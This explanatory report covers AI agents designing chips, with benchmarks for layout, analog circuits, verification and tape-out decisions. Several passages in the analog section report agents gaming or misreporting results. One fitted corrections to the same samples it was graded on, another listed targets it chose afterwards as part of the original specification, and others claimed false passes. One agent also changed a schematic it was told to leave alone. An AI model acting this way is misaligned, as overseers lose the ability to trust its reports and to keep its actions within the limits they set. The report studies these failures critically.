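In layout, AI agents often fail just because they don't know the tools well enough. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that about 92% of the failed scripts used the right command with wrong or missing arguments. Commercial layout software is proprietary, so little of its documentation reaches the training data. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro access to manuals, which raised its first-attempt success from about 19% to 60–63%. Replacing the manuals with "skill packs" of example scripts, ways of adjusting the settings and advice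 on common faults, all drawn from senior engineers, raised it to 80–84%. The same group wrote the packs and the test, so some of the examples may closely resemble the test answers. The packs made no difference on timing-analysis questions, which depend more on mathematics.

Li, Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at reading a tool's report than at working out what caused a problem, but their detailed scores do not support this for the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 75% on reading reports and 73% on finding causes, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better at finding causes. Scores drop more at the next step, when the model has to write a script that the tool will accept. Bad scripts are much easier to fix than poor judgment, because the tool rejects most of them immediately.

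Vague specifications cause a different kind of failure, in which the agent builds something that works but isn't what the customer needed. VerCore's slow branches are an example. Mohammed's agent wrote its own detailed plan from a short prompt, and the plan often left out the definition of the instruction set or gave contradictory sizes for the same data. The agent then made assumptions when it could have asked. Better models are better at filling such gaps, and Krishna and colleagues report that the second Design Conductor can write its own specifications. But a more skilful agent may still build a faster chip that can't survive errors if the prompt leaves out that requirement.

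One way to avoid a vague specification is to start from a program, which defines the right answers exactly. *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code of scientific simulations and a typical input. The agents measured which functions took the most time, rewrote them for high-level synthesis and produced a range of accelerator designs without human help. Someone still has to choose a program and an input that represent what users will run.

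The third source of failure is the handoff from one stage to the next. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* gives the example of a correct netlist that arrives with an outdated timing constraint file or the wrong version of a cell library. The first stage may report success, but the next one produces a bad layout. In Mohammed's processors, each module passed its own tests, but some modules had mismatched data widths or instruction encodings. An engineer had to approve every repair and fix some of the mismatches.

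The test report that an agent reads after a failure is also a handoff, and AIChipBench measured how much its content matters. The same agents attempted the same three tasks with three kinds of report:

| What the report contained | Accepted designs, out of 384 |
|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 144 |
| A warning that the stored data was wrong somewhere | 208 |
| The first wrong item of stored data, and its location | 295 |

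Acceptance doubled with the same models and specifications, so many failures that look like a lack of skill may come from what people chose to show the agent. Engineers can therefore still make a large difference by designing better tests, at least until agents learn to add such checks themselves.

Other failures come from resource limits, not judgment. About a quarter of the correctness attempts in AIChipBench ran out of time, tool calls or tokens before the agent submitted anything. In a separate experiment, increasing the budget by 50% raised acceptance on the longest task from 40% to 59%.

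### From open kits to commercial chips

Most published designs by agents use open process kits or FPGAs because researchers can obtain and discuss them freely. On an FPGA, the transistors and wires already exist, and the software only configures them. Foundries' kits are confidential, so a customer can't post one online or, in many cases, send it to an outside AI company. OpenLayout therefore keeps the kit and the netlist on a local machine and sends the model only summary figures, such as the number of rule violations.

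OpenLayout is also one of the few published tests on a real foundry process, TSMC's 28-nanometre node, which is more than a decade old. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the skill packs, it laid out ten designs, averaging 53 interactions with the layout tools per design. Six finished with no rule violations and all signals on time. A small serial-port controller missed its timing by 0.09 nanoseconds. The three largest designs, with 270,000 to 1.5 million cells, still had 19 to 125 rule violations. Fixing some of these violations requires an engineer to use the layout program's graphical interface. The test did not check that the drawn wires match the netlist, and no foundry customer would tape out without that check.

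An AI chip is far larger than any of these designs. VerCore covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 285,000 copies would fit on an 800 mm² die. Size alone may not be the main obstacle, since an accelerator repeats the same cores many times. Krishna and colleagues say that Design Conductor has no particular trouble with millions of lines of Verilog, and that it fixed faults in a 13-stage processor that can execute instructions out of order, but they have not published results for that processor. A commercial chip also needs analog circuits, test circuits and a power network that works across the whole die, none of which VerCore required.

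Researchers who use newer models still make some decisions themselves. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (October 2026), agents running on models that included Claude Opus 5.5 improved a simple processor. The agents wrote all the RTL and ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts. A person set the goal for each stage, suggested features such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents might have managed without the suggestions, because these features are standard ways to speed up a processor. Deciding when to stop is harder to delegate, because it depends on what another week of improvement is worth.

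Verkor's researchers estimated in spring 2026 that five to ten human experts would still have to guide Design Conductor to a production-ready chip, according to Tom's Hardware. They expect teams of 100 or more to split into small groups that explore many designs at once, and to tape out even the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. The five-to-ten-person estimate may already be too high for simple chips, because it predates the agent's second version, which needs less detailed instructions. It may be too low for a leading-edge accelerator, because the computing an agent needs and the amount of work people must review both grow faster than the design's complexity. Verkor sells the agent and has not yet shown a manufactured chip that a team of this size designed with it.

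## Analog circuits

An AI chip does its arithmetic digitally, but it depends on analog circuits to generate its clock, regulate its power and transfer data to and from other chips. A phase-locked loop (PLL) multiplies the frequency of a quartz crystal to make the clock. Voltage regulators keep the supply voltage steady when thousands of arithmetic units start working at the same time. The memory interface has to sample each incoming bit at the right moment. Many of the fastest links to other chips use an analog-to-digital converter, which turns the received voltage into numbers so that digital logic can correct distortion in the signal.

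### Why small wires matter

Any two neighbouring wires form a small capacitor. In a digital circuit, this stray capacitance mostly slows signals down, which the timing software allows for, but in an analog circuit it can change the result. In one converter designed by an agent, the layout gave one output of a comparator (a circuit that decides which of two voltages is higher) half a femtofarad more stray capacitance than the other. This tiny imbalance made the comparator's threshold drift by up to 35 millivolts, although an 11-bit converter with a range of 1.8 volts must distinguish steps of less than 1 millivolt.

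Such effects show up only after layout, when software extracts the stray resistance and capacitance of every wire for a second simulation. Over many designs, engineers learn which wires to keep short, symmetrical or shielded. *The Code Behind the Layout* (Chu, Li et al., 2026) describes analog layout as one of the least automated stages of chip design. Engineers typically redraw even a current mirror, a simple circuit that copies a current, for each new size and process, and they rarely record their reasons.

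Researchers have tried to store this knowledge in generators, programs that draw a whole family of layouts from a few parameters. But an expert has to write each generator, and the effort is worthwhile only if people reuse it. Language models have reduced that effort enough to make a generator worth writing even for a single circuit.

### Roles and milestones

Kentaro Yoshioka's *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, from October 2026, is the most detailed public study of agents doing this work. Yoshioka used general-purpose coding agents with no special training in circuits, and SKY130, an open design kit for a 130-nanometre process. The work was divided among three parties:

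- The human designer sets the specification, the acceptance criteria and limits such as maximum area, and reviews problems that the supervising agent escalates.
- The design agent writes programs that produce the netlist and layout, runs the design tools, reads the results and revises its programs, often hundreds of times.
- The supervising agent, a separate language model, sends standard prompts, reads the logs and re-tests the results. It gives no design advice, but if the design agent gets stuck it can call in a helper agent with a stronger model. The study counts this as an intervention.

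Each block passes through five milestones:

1. The agent writes a working model of the block's behaviour.
2. The schematic meets the specification under typical conditions and still works with slow and fast transistors.
3. The layout obeys the geometric rules and matches the netlist.
4. The agent simulates the circuit with the extracted stray effects.
5. The agent submits a final report, and the block counts as signed off if it meets its specification.

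The supervising agent also sends three fixed prompts, similar to what an experienced designer would ask in a review. After the third milestone, it tells the design agent to check an image of the layout for empty space, asymmetry and badly routed sensitive wires. After the fourth, it asks for an explanation of any lost performance, based on experiments that change one thing at a time. Before the fifth, it asks for a list of anything that could pass the layout checks and still make the chip fail.

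The agents took four blocks to signoff:

| Block | Design agent | Starting material | Area | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-bit converter | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Specification and reference design | 0.036 mm² | 63.7 decibels |
| High-precision converter | GPT-6 | Specification and behavioural model | 0.977 mm² | 96.6 decibels |
| PLL | GPT-6.1 Sol | Specification | 0.279 mm² | 9.8 picoseconds of jitter |
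| Microphone amplifier | Gemini 4 Neon | Specification | 0.991 mm² | Adjustable gain of 6–24 decibels |

The PLL is the closest to something an AI chip needs. It produces clocks of 0.4 to 1 gigahertz, and its jitter, the variation in when the ticks arrive, is 9.8 picoseconds, or about 1% of a clock cycle. That might be good enough for slow digital logic but not for a fast link. A 112-gigabit link that sends two bits per symbol has a new symbol every 18 picoseconds, so that much jitter would make the link unusable.

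The PLL run took 52 hours, during which the agent found an error in its own noise estimate and withdrew its claim to have reached earlier milestones. It was less careful about size until someone set a limit, and its first layout was about five times as large as the final one.

### Three runs of one converter

The 11-bit converter measures a voltage in the way that someone might weigh an object with a set of weights, each half as heavy as the last. Capacitors serve as the weights. The usual measure of quality is the ratio of the signal to noise and distortion, in decibels, and each extra bit of precision requires about 6 decibels. The target was 60 decibels after layout. Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed the converter three times, with different starting material:

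| | Reference design | Specification and prescribed procedure | Specification alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to schematic | 4.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Quality of schematic | 66.0 dB | 66.8 dB | 61.2 dB |
| Time from start of layout to first clean layout | 0.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Quality after first layout | 57.7 dB | 53.9 dB | 52.2 dB |
| Final quality | 63.7 dB | 62.0 dB | 59.9 dB |
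| Final area | 0.036 mm² | 0.055 mm² | 0.100 mm² |
| Time to signoff | 18.9 hours | 26.8 hours | Missed |
| Interventions | None | Helper agent | Four human hints and helper agent |

The reference came from Yoshioka's own 65-nanometre converter. It included the architecture, a netlist, design notes and pictures of the floorplan, but no layout file or process-specific numbers. It made little difference to the schematic and helped mainly with the layout, where the agent could copy the arrangement of the blocks. The other agents had to invent their own arrangement and left too much room for wiring.

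The prescribed procedure required the agent to model every block first, use the models to set each block's specification, and connect the blocks only after each had passed its tests. The resulting schematic was much better than the one from the run from specification alone, and it used half the power. The procedure did not speed up the layout, and the agent needed a helper to repair the circuit afterwards.

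Given only the specification, the agent got stuck on distortion in the switch that samples the input. A person gave it four hints about how to isolate, check and size the switch. A helper agent took over after layout, but at the deadline the converter was still 0.1 decibels short of its target under typical conditions, and it also failed with slow and fast transistors. The helper had shrunk the capacitors to make the converter faster, which made the wires' stray capacitance relatively larger and distorted the weights.

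Each condition had only one run, so luck may explain part of the difference. But the ranking is plausible, because the agent with the most expert material needed the least help.

The run with no interventions still had human input. Before layout began in each of the three runs, the agents received a human designer's written guideline to arrange each bit's capacitors around a common centre, give all the capacitors equal wiring, and keep the resistance of the reference voltage's path low and equal on both sides. Yoshioka counts this as a fixed input rather than an intervention because it did not depend on how a run was going. Yoshioka did not repeat the runs without the guideline, so how much it helped is unknown. The specification was also scaled from a working design, so the agents did not have to find out whether their target was achievable.

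### A fault in the capacitor array

In the run with the reference design, quality fell from 66.0 to 57.7 decibels after the first layout, a loss of more than one bit. The fault arose, and the agent repaired it, as follows:

1. Each bit has its own group of identical small capacitors, and its weight depends on how many it has.
2. The wires to a bit's capacitors run close to a plate that the whole array shares. The stray capacitance between them adds to the bit's weight. This is harmless if every bit gains the same percentage, because the ratios between the weights stay the same.
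3. The agent had scattered the smaller bits' capacitors across the array, so they needed more wire per capacitor than the largest bit's. Suppose the wires added 5% to a small bit and 2% to the largest. A bit with four capacitors would then weigh 4.20 units when it should weigh 4.08.
4. The agent removed one kind of stray effect at a time from the extracted circuit and simulated it again. The coupling between the bits' wires and the shared plate accounted for the loss on its own.
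5. It put the extracted weights into a simple model of the converter written in Python, which confirmed the explanation.
6. It moved the smaller bits to the centre of the array and the largest to the outer ring, so that each capacitor had about the same coupling. Quality rose to 63.6 decibels.

The agent made this diagnosis without help, and diagnoses like it made analog layout an expert craft. But the supervising agent's standard prompt included an instruction to change one thing at a time, and the guideline already specified equal wiring. The agent had followed the advice about a common centre but neglected the advice about wiring, then worked out from its own experiments why both mattered.

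Finding and repairing such losses was the slowest stage of all three runs, at 8 to 14 hours.

### False passes

Agents reported several successes that turned out to be wrong. In the run with the reference design, the agent first claimed 67.0 decibels after layout. The extraction software had treated the capacitance between signal wires as capacitance to ground, which hid the fault in the array. A logic block passed the comparison with its netlist even though some of its wires were unconnected. In the run from specification alone, the helper agent calculated new bit weights from the converter's output and claimed 61.8 decibels. A real chip would need extra calibration circuits to obtain those weights, so the supervising agent rejected the result.

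The design agents' own checks missed all of these errors. The supervising agent and its independent tests caught them, so the reviewer did not have to be human. But a person decided that a separate agent should repeat the tests from raw data, and also decided what that agent should accept.

Yoshioka also tried running the agent without a supervisor. Gemini 4 Neon received two short prompts asking for a 13-bit converter and its layout. It chose a target of 74 decibels, divided the layout among four agents working in parallel, and finished it in under 29 minutes. The result reached only 67.3 decibels. The agent traced this to the same coupling fault but did not repair it, because nobody had told it to. It then reported 70.6 decibels after fitting corrections to the same 64 samples it was being graded on, and listed some targets it had chosen afterwards as part of the original specification.

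AI agents sometimes notice when they have wrongly passed a design. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (Noori Zadeh, Prasad and Elamien, 2026) describes a team of agents that designed a filter for wearable heart monitors. One property had to be at least 330 degrees. The agents found that they had measured it as 368.6 degrees when the true value was 320.7, and correcting the error disqualified their strongest candidate.

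### What agents can take over

Yoshioka rates how suitable each kind of task is for delegation:

| Task | Rating |
|---|---|
| Moving a design to a new process with a reference | Very good |
| Designing a schematic to a specification | Good |
| Drawing a block that passes the layout checks | Good |
| Precision converters and PLLs | Good |
| Layout by several agents in parallel | Promising |
| Choosing a floorplan and area from scratch | Fair |
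| Finding and repairing losses after layout | Fair |
| Checking their own work | Poor to fair |
| Debugging from symptoms (local models) | Poor |
| Knowing when to stop | Poor |

Most of the low ratings are for deciding whether a result is right or good enough. The rating for debugging has the weakest support, since it rests on one task and two models. Yoshioka tested the models on six tasks using a foundry's commercial 65-nanometre design kit, and ran them on university servers to keep the confidential kit off cloud services. Kimi K3 passed five tasks, including repairing a layout with four hidden faults and designing an amplifier from a specification. MiniMax M3 passed only the two simplest, and in one run it changed a schematic it had been told to leave alone. Neither model repaired a voltage regulator with three hidden defects, though K3 failed because it ran out of time.

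Knowing when to stop is hard partly because an agent cannot always tell that it has succeeded. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, where the final tests are hidden, one agent had a passing amplifier after about three hours but kept editing for another 83 minutes and submitted a version that was too noisy. An earlier deadline would have helped here, but extending the benchmark's time limit from two hours to six raised the success rates of five agents by 14 to 20 percentage points.

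### Do stronger models still need the expert's notes?

The same benchmark measured how much expert material helps with schematics. It has 50 tasks from 17 chip designers, and success rates at two hours ranged from 8% to 78%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. General written advice changed the six-hour results by between −6 and +3 points. A circuit structure matched to the task, with the sizes left blank, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 59% to 78%. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by ten points after two hours but by less than one point after six. The stronger model could evidently find a suitable structure by itself, so being given one mainly saved it time.

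Some researchers have built more expert knowledge into the system. Kochar, Lee and Chandrakasan (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design*, restricted agents to expert templates for converters. In *OPERA*, Saxena and Mandal (2026) used lecture slides, recipes and worked examples to teach an agent to size amplifiers from equations, and the agent saved what it learned as reusable rules. The designer also chose between two or three simulated options at set points, such as the floorplan. All six amplifiers met their targets after layout across 15 combinations of transistor speed and temperature. At the schematic stage, the agent needed 30 to 54 simulations to find a passing design, while a standard optimiser typically needed 45 to 204. The taught method probably explains much of the difference, but the designer's choices may have contributed too.

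Expert-written generators can also help an agent accomplish more in layout. Chu and colleagues found that an agent's single edit to a generator could produce correct layouts for 17 sizes of a circuit. GPT-6.1 succeeded in 44 of 52 attempts when it could edit a complete generator, but in only one of 119 when it had to draw the shapes itself. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many attempts failed only because the reply exceeded a short length limit. Claude Opus 5.5, which had clearer instructions about format, could use either method.

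### Newer processes

A 130-nanometre process is a poor guide to the 2- and 3-nanometre processes used for AI chips, where wires have much higher resistance and the geometric rules are stricter. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 165 layout tasks on 13 design kits that range from 180 nanometres down to 3. The circuit and its transistor sizes are fixed, so the agent decides only how to draw them. A layout scores zero if it fails any physical or functional check, and otherwise scores up to 100 for electrical performance and area.

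The researchers tested seven models on 21 public tasks and 19 private ones. The private tasks used commercial software and came from designs that had already been taped out. They included five clock and timing circuits, one interface and one voltage regulator, all types that AI chips need. The best average was 80 on the public tasks and 67 on the private ones. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't measure how much harder new processes are, and only one task was at 3 nanometres. Still, the results show that agents can do useful layout work outside the open kits. GPT-6.1 Sol's best score on the private tasks cost about $7 per task in model fees.

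Qualcomm has tried AI agents on a commercial 22-nanometre process. *RFChipAgent* (Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under human supervision, the system chose a structure for a 60-gigahertz radio amplifier and sized its components in about two hours for $156. The team did not lay out the amplifier, and at 60 gigahertz the wiring can greatly change how it behaves.

Standard checks can also miss poor layouts. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 40 layout tasks on the 130-nanometre kit, accepted 21% of attempts overall and 71% of GPT-6 Astra's. All three of Astra's layouts for one oscillator worked in simulation, but they were more than 22 times as long as they were wide, which would make them very hard to fit into a chip. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drew a 30-milliamp voltage regulator that passed the layout checks and every simulation. However, its output current had to pass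 through ten small vertical connections, each rated for 0.48 milliamps, when it needed at least 63 of them. The benchmark could detect the shortage because analog engineers helped write its extra quality measures. An agent could run the same calculation once someone thought to ask for it.

### Mismatch and missing silicon

Transistors or capacitors drawn identically never come out of the factory exactly alike. Yoshioka's simulations leave out this random mismatch, a serious omission for a converter whose precision depends on the ratios between capacitors. The 11-bit results also leave out electrical noise. None of the blocks includes connections to the outside of the chip or protection against static electricity, and nobody has manufactured them. Clarke reports in *Celera samples analog IC designed by AI* that the start-up Celera is already sending customers samples of a power converter that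 its automated platform designed in days. That account comes from the company and does not measure how much its engineers contributed.

The biomedical filter is a better test of mismatch. The agents combined techniques from published papers into a new circuit, tried 37 sets of sizes and built 14 versions of the layout. Noori Zadeh and colleagues then simulated the finished layout with 1,024 random sets of component variations. The filter's cutoff frequency averaged 248.6 hertz, with a standard deviation of 3.7 hertz. The permitted range was 245 to 255 hertz. In a smaller test before layout, 82% of simulated chips met every requirement tested. The filter has not been manufactured either.

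A person approved the filter's specification and layout plan, and made four decisions during the layout. In one, the person approved extra rows of dummy transistors, then reversed the decision when the agents measured that the rows took up 5.6% of the area. In another, the person accepted a small failure under one set of conditions.

The finished filter met its full specification in only 16 of 45 combinations of transistor speed, supply voltage and temperature. A failure at 70°C might not matter for a heart monitor worn on the skin, but it could be a reason to reject a clock generator on an AI chip, which may run at that temperature all day.

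## Deciding that a design is ready to manufacture

A company tapes out a chip when someone decides that further checking isn't worth the delay. By then, simulators, proof tools, emulators and layout checkers have produced more results than anyone could read. These results don't provide a probability that the chip will work, so someone has to weigh them.

### Why nobody tests everything

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible combinations of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years on one computer, or 10^13 years on a billion computers. An adder is also an easy case, because its output depends only on its present inputs. A processor core stores earlier values in its registers, so the same input can produce different results at different times.

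Simulation can test only a sample of a design's possible behavior, and coverage figures describe how much of the design that sample reached. Code coverage counts the lines and branches of RTL that ran. Functional coverage counts how many of the situations an engineer listed beforehand occurred during simulation, such as a write arriving when a buffer is full. If nobody thought to list a situation, functional coverage can reach 100% without that situation being tested.

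Full coverage doesn't mean that the results were right, either. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests for whatever earlier tests missed. On three small designs, coverage started between 67% and 92% and reached 100% within eight rounds in every logged run. But Vedantam had not yet connected the agent's tests to the scoreboard, a program that compares each output with the correct one, so wrong data could have gone unnoticed even at full coverage. When connected to the original testbench, the scoreboard exposed a bug in Vedantam's own test code.

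Emulators and FPGA prototypes let engineers test a much larger sample of a chip's behavior than simulators do. If a simulator ran 1,000 clock cycles of a whole chip per second (a figure for illustration), it would take 23 days to reproduce one second of a 2-gigahertz chip's operation. An emulator a thousand times faster would take about half an hour. In April, Siemens (2026) claimed that NVIDIA had captured trillions of cycles in days on its FPGA-based system. A 2-gigahertz chip runs a trillion cycles in just over eight minutes, so a customer will probably run more cycles on the first day with the chip than its designers ran in all their testing before manufacture.

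### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification rules out many input combinations at once instead of trying each one. To compare two adders, the software turns both circuits into logical equations and searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. If it proves that the outputs match whenever the first input bit is 0, whatever the other 127 bits are, it has ruled out half the combinations. It continues until it finds a difference or has ruled out every combination.

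Often there is no second circuit to compare with, so an engineer has to write properties, which are statements about what the design must always or never do. For an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several blocks may use a shared connection, the engineer might write that it never grants access to two blocks at once. The software could prove this for an arbiter that never grants access to any block, so the engineer also needs a second property, for example that every request is granted within 16 cycles.

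A proof also depends on assumptions about the inputs. The engineer may tell the software that a block keeps its request active until it gets access. If the real block sometimes drops the request early, the proof doesn't apply to the chip. For large designs, the software may produce only a bounded proof, which covers, for example, the first 50 cycles after a reset. Someone has to decide whether a fault could take longer than that to appear.

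Verification engineers write most properties from the specification, and designers add some for their own blocks. Companies can also buy ready-made sets of properties for standard connections, and some tools generate generic checks automatically. *Verification is eating the schedule*, design-software vendor Sigasi's summary of a 2024 industry survey, reports that use of these automatic tools is growing by about 8.7% a year, compared with 5.8% for ordinary property checking.

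AI models can now draft properties too. Siemens offers a tool for this called Property Assist. Cadence lists formal analysis among the tasks of its ChipStack agent, but did not report in its announcement how many of the agent's properties were right. Translating a clear English sentence into a property is probably no longer a serious obstacle, given how quickly models have mastered benchmarks for writing RTL. It is harder to tell whether a set of properties is complete. One method is to insert faults into the design and count how many the properties catch, but this tests only the kinds of fault that someone thought of. An agent might also derive properties from the RTL instead of the specification, and could then prove that the design meets a property that is itself wrong.

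### Physical signoff

The physical checks come closer to being complete. Timing software adds up the delays of the cells and wires along each path and compares the total with the time available, so it covers every combination of inputs without simulating any of them. Rule checkers examine every shape in the layout.

People still influence the result through what they tell the software. Engineers tell the timing program which paths are allowed two clock cycles instead of one. If they include a path by mistake, the program will pass it and the chip may fail at full speed. The voltage check depends on which parts of the chip switch at the same moment, so someone has to choose workloads that are demanding enough. If a foundry agrees to waive a rule for one block, someone has to judge that the exception is safe.

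An agent could make these choices, and the tools would catch many of its errors, though not an exception or a workload that was valid but wrong. The analog agents that reported false passes had a similar problem, because their software worked correctly but checked the wrong thing.

### How often the first chip works

Siemens has surveyed engineers about verification since 2007, with Wilson Research Group running the recent surveys. Its training site, Verification Academy, reports that in 2026 only 5% of participants working on custom chips had achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first version went into production. The rate used to be much higher:

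| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 30–33%, except for 26% in 2018 |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The figures up to 2020 come from Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and those for 2022 and 2024 from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

The fall from 24% to 14% is hard to interpret because part of it may come from a change in who answered the survey. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, Siemens recruited people from industry lists until 2022, then switched to a company that supplies screened participants. But Siemens' accounts conflict, because Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes recruitment from industry lists in 2024 too.

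The fall from 14% to 5% is better evidence, since Siemens says it used the same method both times. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 320 people working on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Chance would usually move such a figure by no more than two or three percentage points. An unusually large share of participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which probably makes the result more relevant to AI chips than to chips in general.

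A respin doesn't always mean someone misjudged the first version. OpenAI's second version of Jalapeño, for example, improved the chip's performance per watt. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Planning for respins gives a company less reason to perfect the first version.

### Why chips need respins

Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary by the survey's lead, Harry Foster, lists logic and functional errors as a major cause of respins. It also lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, but gives no percentages. Foster cautions that the survey does not establish why first-silicon success has fallen. In the 2022 survey, participants attributed about half of failures to logic or functional flaws, according to SemiWiki.

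Many of these flaws begin in the specification. In the 2022 results, Foster identified design errors as the leading cause of functional flaws, and changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as another common problem. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins in the 2024 survey to design errors caused by changes in the specification, though he may have merged two categories that Foster keeps apart. Either way, simulation and proof offer little protection against a flawed specification, because both check the design against it.

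Other faults appear only when separately tested parts work together. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a chip can fail even after its coverage is complete, its properties are proved and its software has started in emulation. Suppose that firmware slows the clock when the chip gets hot, and that a memory controller must receive a reply within a fixed time. Each could meet its own specification, yet the memory might fail on a hot day under heavy load. To catch this before tape-out, somebody would have to suspect that the two could interact. An agent with access to both specifications might do this better than two teams that seldom talk to each other.

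### Where engineers' time goes

Participants in the 2026 survey estimated that functional verification took 49% of project time on average, well below the 60–70% of design work that other sources give. Siemens (2026) wrote "up to 70 percent" in a July product announcement, six weeks before it published the survey. The figures measure slightly different things, and "up to 70 percent" is a maximum, while the survey's 49% is an average.

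Siemens found in 2022 that design engineers spent 49% of their time on verification. That figure doesn't count the work of verification engineers, who Siemens found often outnumber designers five to one on processor projects. Verification engineers spend 47% of their time debugging, according to Sigasi. Debugging is the least predictable part of the schedule because one bug may take an hour and another a month.

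AI is already common in verification but mostly does isolated tasks. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants, some of whom worked on FPGAs, used AI beyond pilot projects. Only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. The survey's definition of AI included older machine learning. Participants mainly used AI for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The main obstacles were existing tools, poor data and lack of trust, not cost.

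Chips that reached production by mid-2026 went through most of their verification in 2024 and 2025, before the current agents existed, and their designs were also becoming more complicated. The 5% success rate therefore doesn't show that AI is no help. The 2028 survey should be a better test.

### What vendors claim, and what others have found

At the Computex trade show, Cadence announced that ChipStack could cut a typical five-week verification loop at NVIDIA to less than a day, a speed-up of more than 40 times. In the version that NVIDIA demonstrated, OpenAI's Codex directs ChipStack, which runs Cadence's simulator and proof software, according to Futurum's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex* (2026). Cadence's *You'll Still Do the Work* (2026) adds that the RTL was production-grade and that the company had reported a speed-up of only 10 times a few months earlier.

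These are vendor claims about time. Cadence does not say in either text how many bugs the agents found or missed. Agents could finish sooner by running the same tests without waiting through nights and weekends for someone to read the results, which would be a real gain with little risk. They could also finish sooner by running fewer tests, which would save nothing if the chip then needed a respin.

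Cadence's claim also covers only one of the many loops in a project. Cadence does not claim that all verification would become 40 times faster, which would cut verification from 49% of project time to about 1% of the original total and make the whole project take roughly half as long.

Other vendors' figures cover less of the job:

- Siemens describes its agents as "self-verifying" because conventional design software checks their decisions. Its claimed speed-up of more than 10 times is for measuring the delay and power of library cells, not for functional verification.
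- Siemens (2026) had announced agents for functional verification in February, which work within limits that the customer sets.
- NVIDIA says that Cadence's proof software and Synopsys's simulator run 1.5 times as fast on its Vera processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026). This gives engineers their results sooner but doesn't replace any of their decisions.

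In AIChipBench, 45 of 69 designs that had passed the hidden final tests failed when researchers retested them independently with new inputs and conditions. Specialists wrote the hidden tests, which suggests that people, like agents, can stop checking too early. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a conventional program, STG, that builds testbenches from the structure of a design. It was faster and more reliable than methods in which a language model repeatedly revises a testbench. STG is less useful when the structure doesn't reveal what the designer intended. A language model should help most in those cases because it can read the specification.

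Buyers have had few ways to compare products. In *Agentic AI and the Future of Chip Design*, Rajendiran (2026) reports on a June panel of executives and engineers from design-software companies. Several complained that the industry had no common benchmarks for quality. *DVBench* (2026), published in November, is an attempt to provide one for agents that do verification with UVM, the industry's main framework for testbenches. None of the panelists argued that fully autonomous tape-outs were imminent, although several of their companies sell AI agents and would benefit if customers believed it.

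### When should a company stop checking?

Suppose a team could tape out today or spend another month checking. Waiting costs one month for certain. Taping out now risks a respin, which might cost four. If p is the chance of a respin now and q is the chance after another month, waiting reduces the expected delay only if

4 × (p − q) > 1

so the extra month has to cut the chance of a respin by more than 25 percentage points. If it cut the chance from 60% to 40%, it would save 0.8 months on average and cost one, so the team should tape out. For a repair that takes only two months, the threshold is 50 points. For one that takes eight months, it is 12.5.

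A respin also costs money. Suppose it would waste $40 million on masks and wafers, and each month of delay costs the company $20 million in lost sales. Another month of checking is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a respin by more than about 17 percentage points, because 20 ÷ (4 × 20 + 40) is about 0.17. If each month of delay costs $100 million, the threshold rises to about 23 points. A company with a very valuable chip should be more willing to tape out early, because masks and wafers make up a smaller share of what a respin would cost it.

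The difficulty is in estimating p and q. A team might look at how many serious bugs it has found each month. If the numbers were 40, 20, 10 and 5, and the pattern continued, about five bugs would remain and another month would find half of them. Software can work around some bugs, so the team also has to guess how likely each one is to force a respin. Assuming that the bugs are independent, the results are:

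| Chance that each bug forces a respin | Chance of a respin now | Chance after another month | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 23% | 18 points |
| 20% | 67% | 43% | 24 points |
| 30% | 83% | 59% | 24 points |

In this model, halving the number of bugs raises the chance of avoiding a respin from x² to x, so it can never reduce the chance of a respin by more than 25 percentage points. If delay were the only cost, the team should always tape out rather than wait. Once the cost of masks and wafers is included, waiting is justified in the lower two rows at either cost of delay, but in the top row only if a month costs $20 million. The model counts only one respin, so it would be misleading for a team that still had dozens of serious bugs, some of which might survive into the second version.

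The calculation depends on the assumption that the bugs are running out, but the monthly bug count could also be falling because the tests keep exercising the same parts of the chip. An engineer who remembers what the tests missed on the last project may be able to tell which is happening. An AI agent that has read every log and bug report from that project, which no engineer has time to do, might also be able to tell.

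Delaying manufacture to find more bugs is less useful when the chip will almost certainly need a respin anyway. One respin can fix every bug that engineers have found by then, and real silicon runs tests far faster than an emulator. A bug that stops the chip from starting is still worth catching beforehand, because engineers can't find the others until it is fixed. With first-silicon success at 5%, many teams may sensibly concentrate on making the first version good enough to test.

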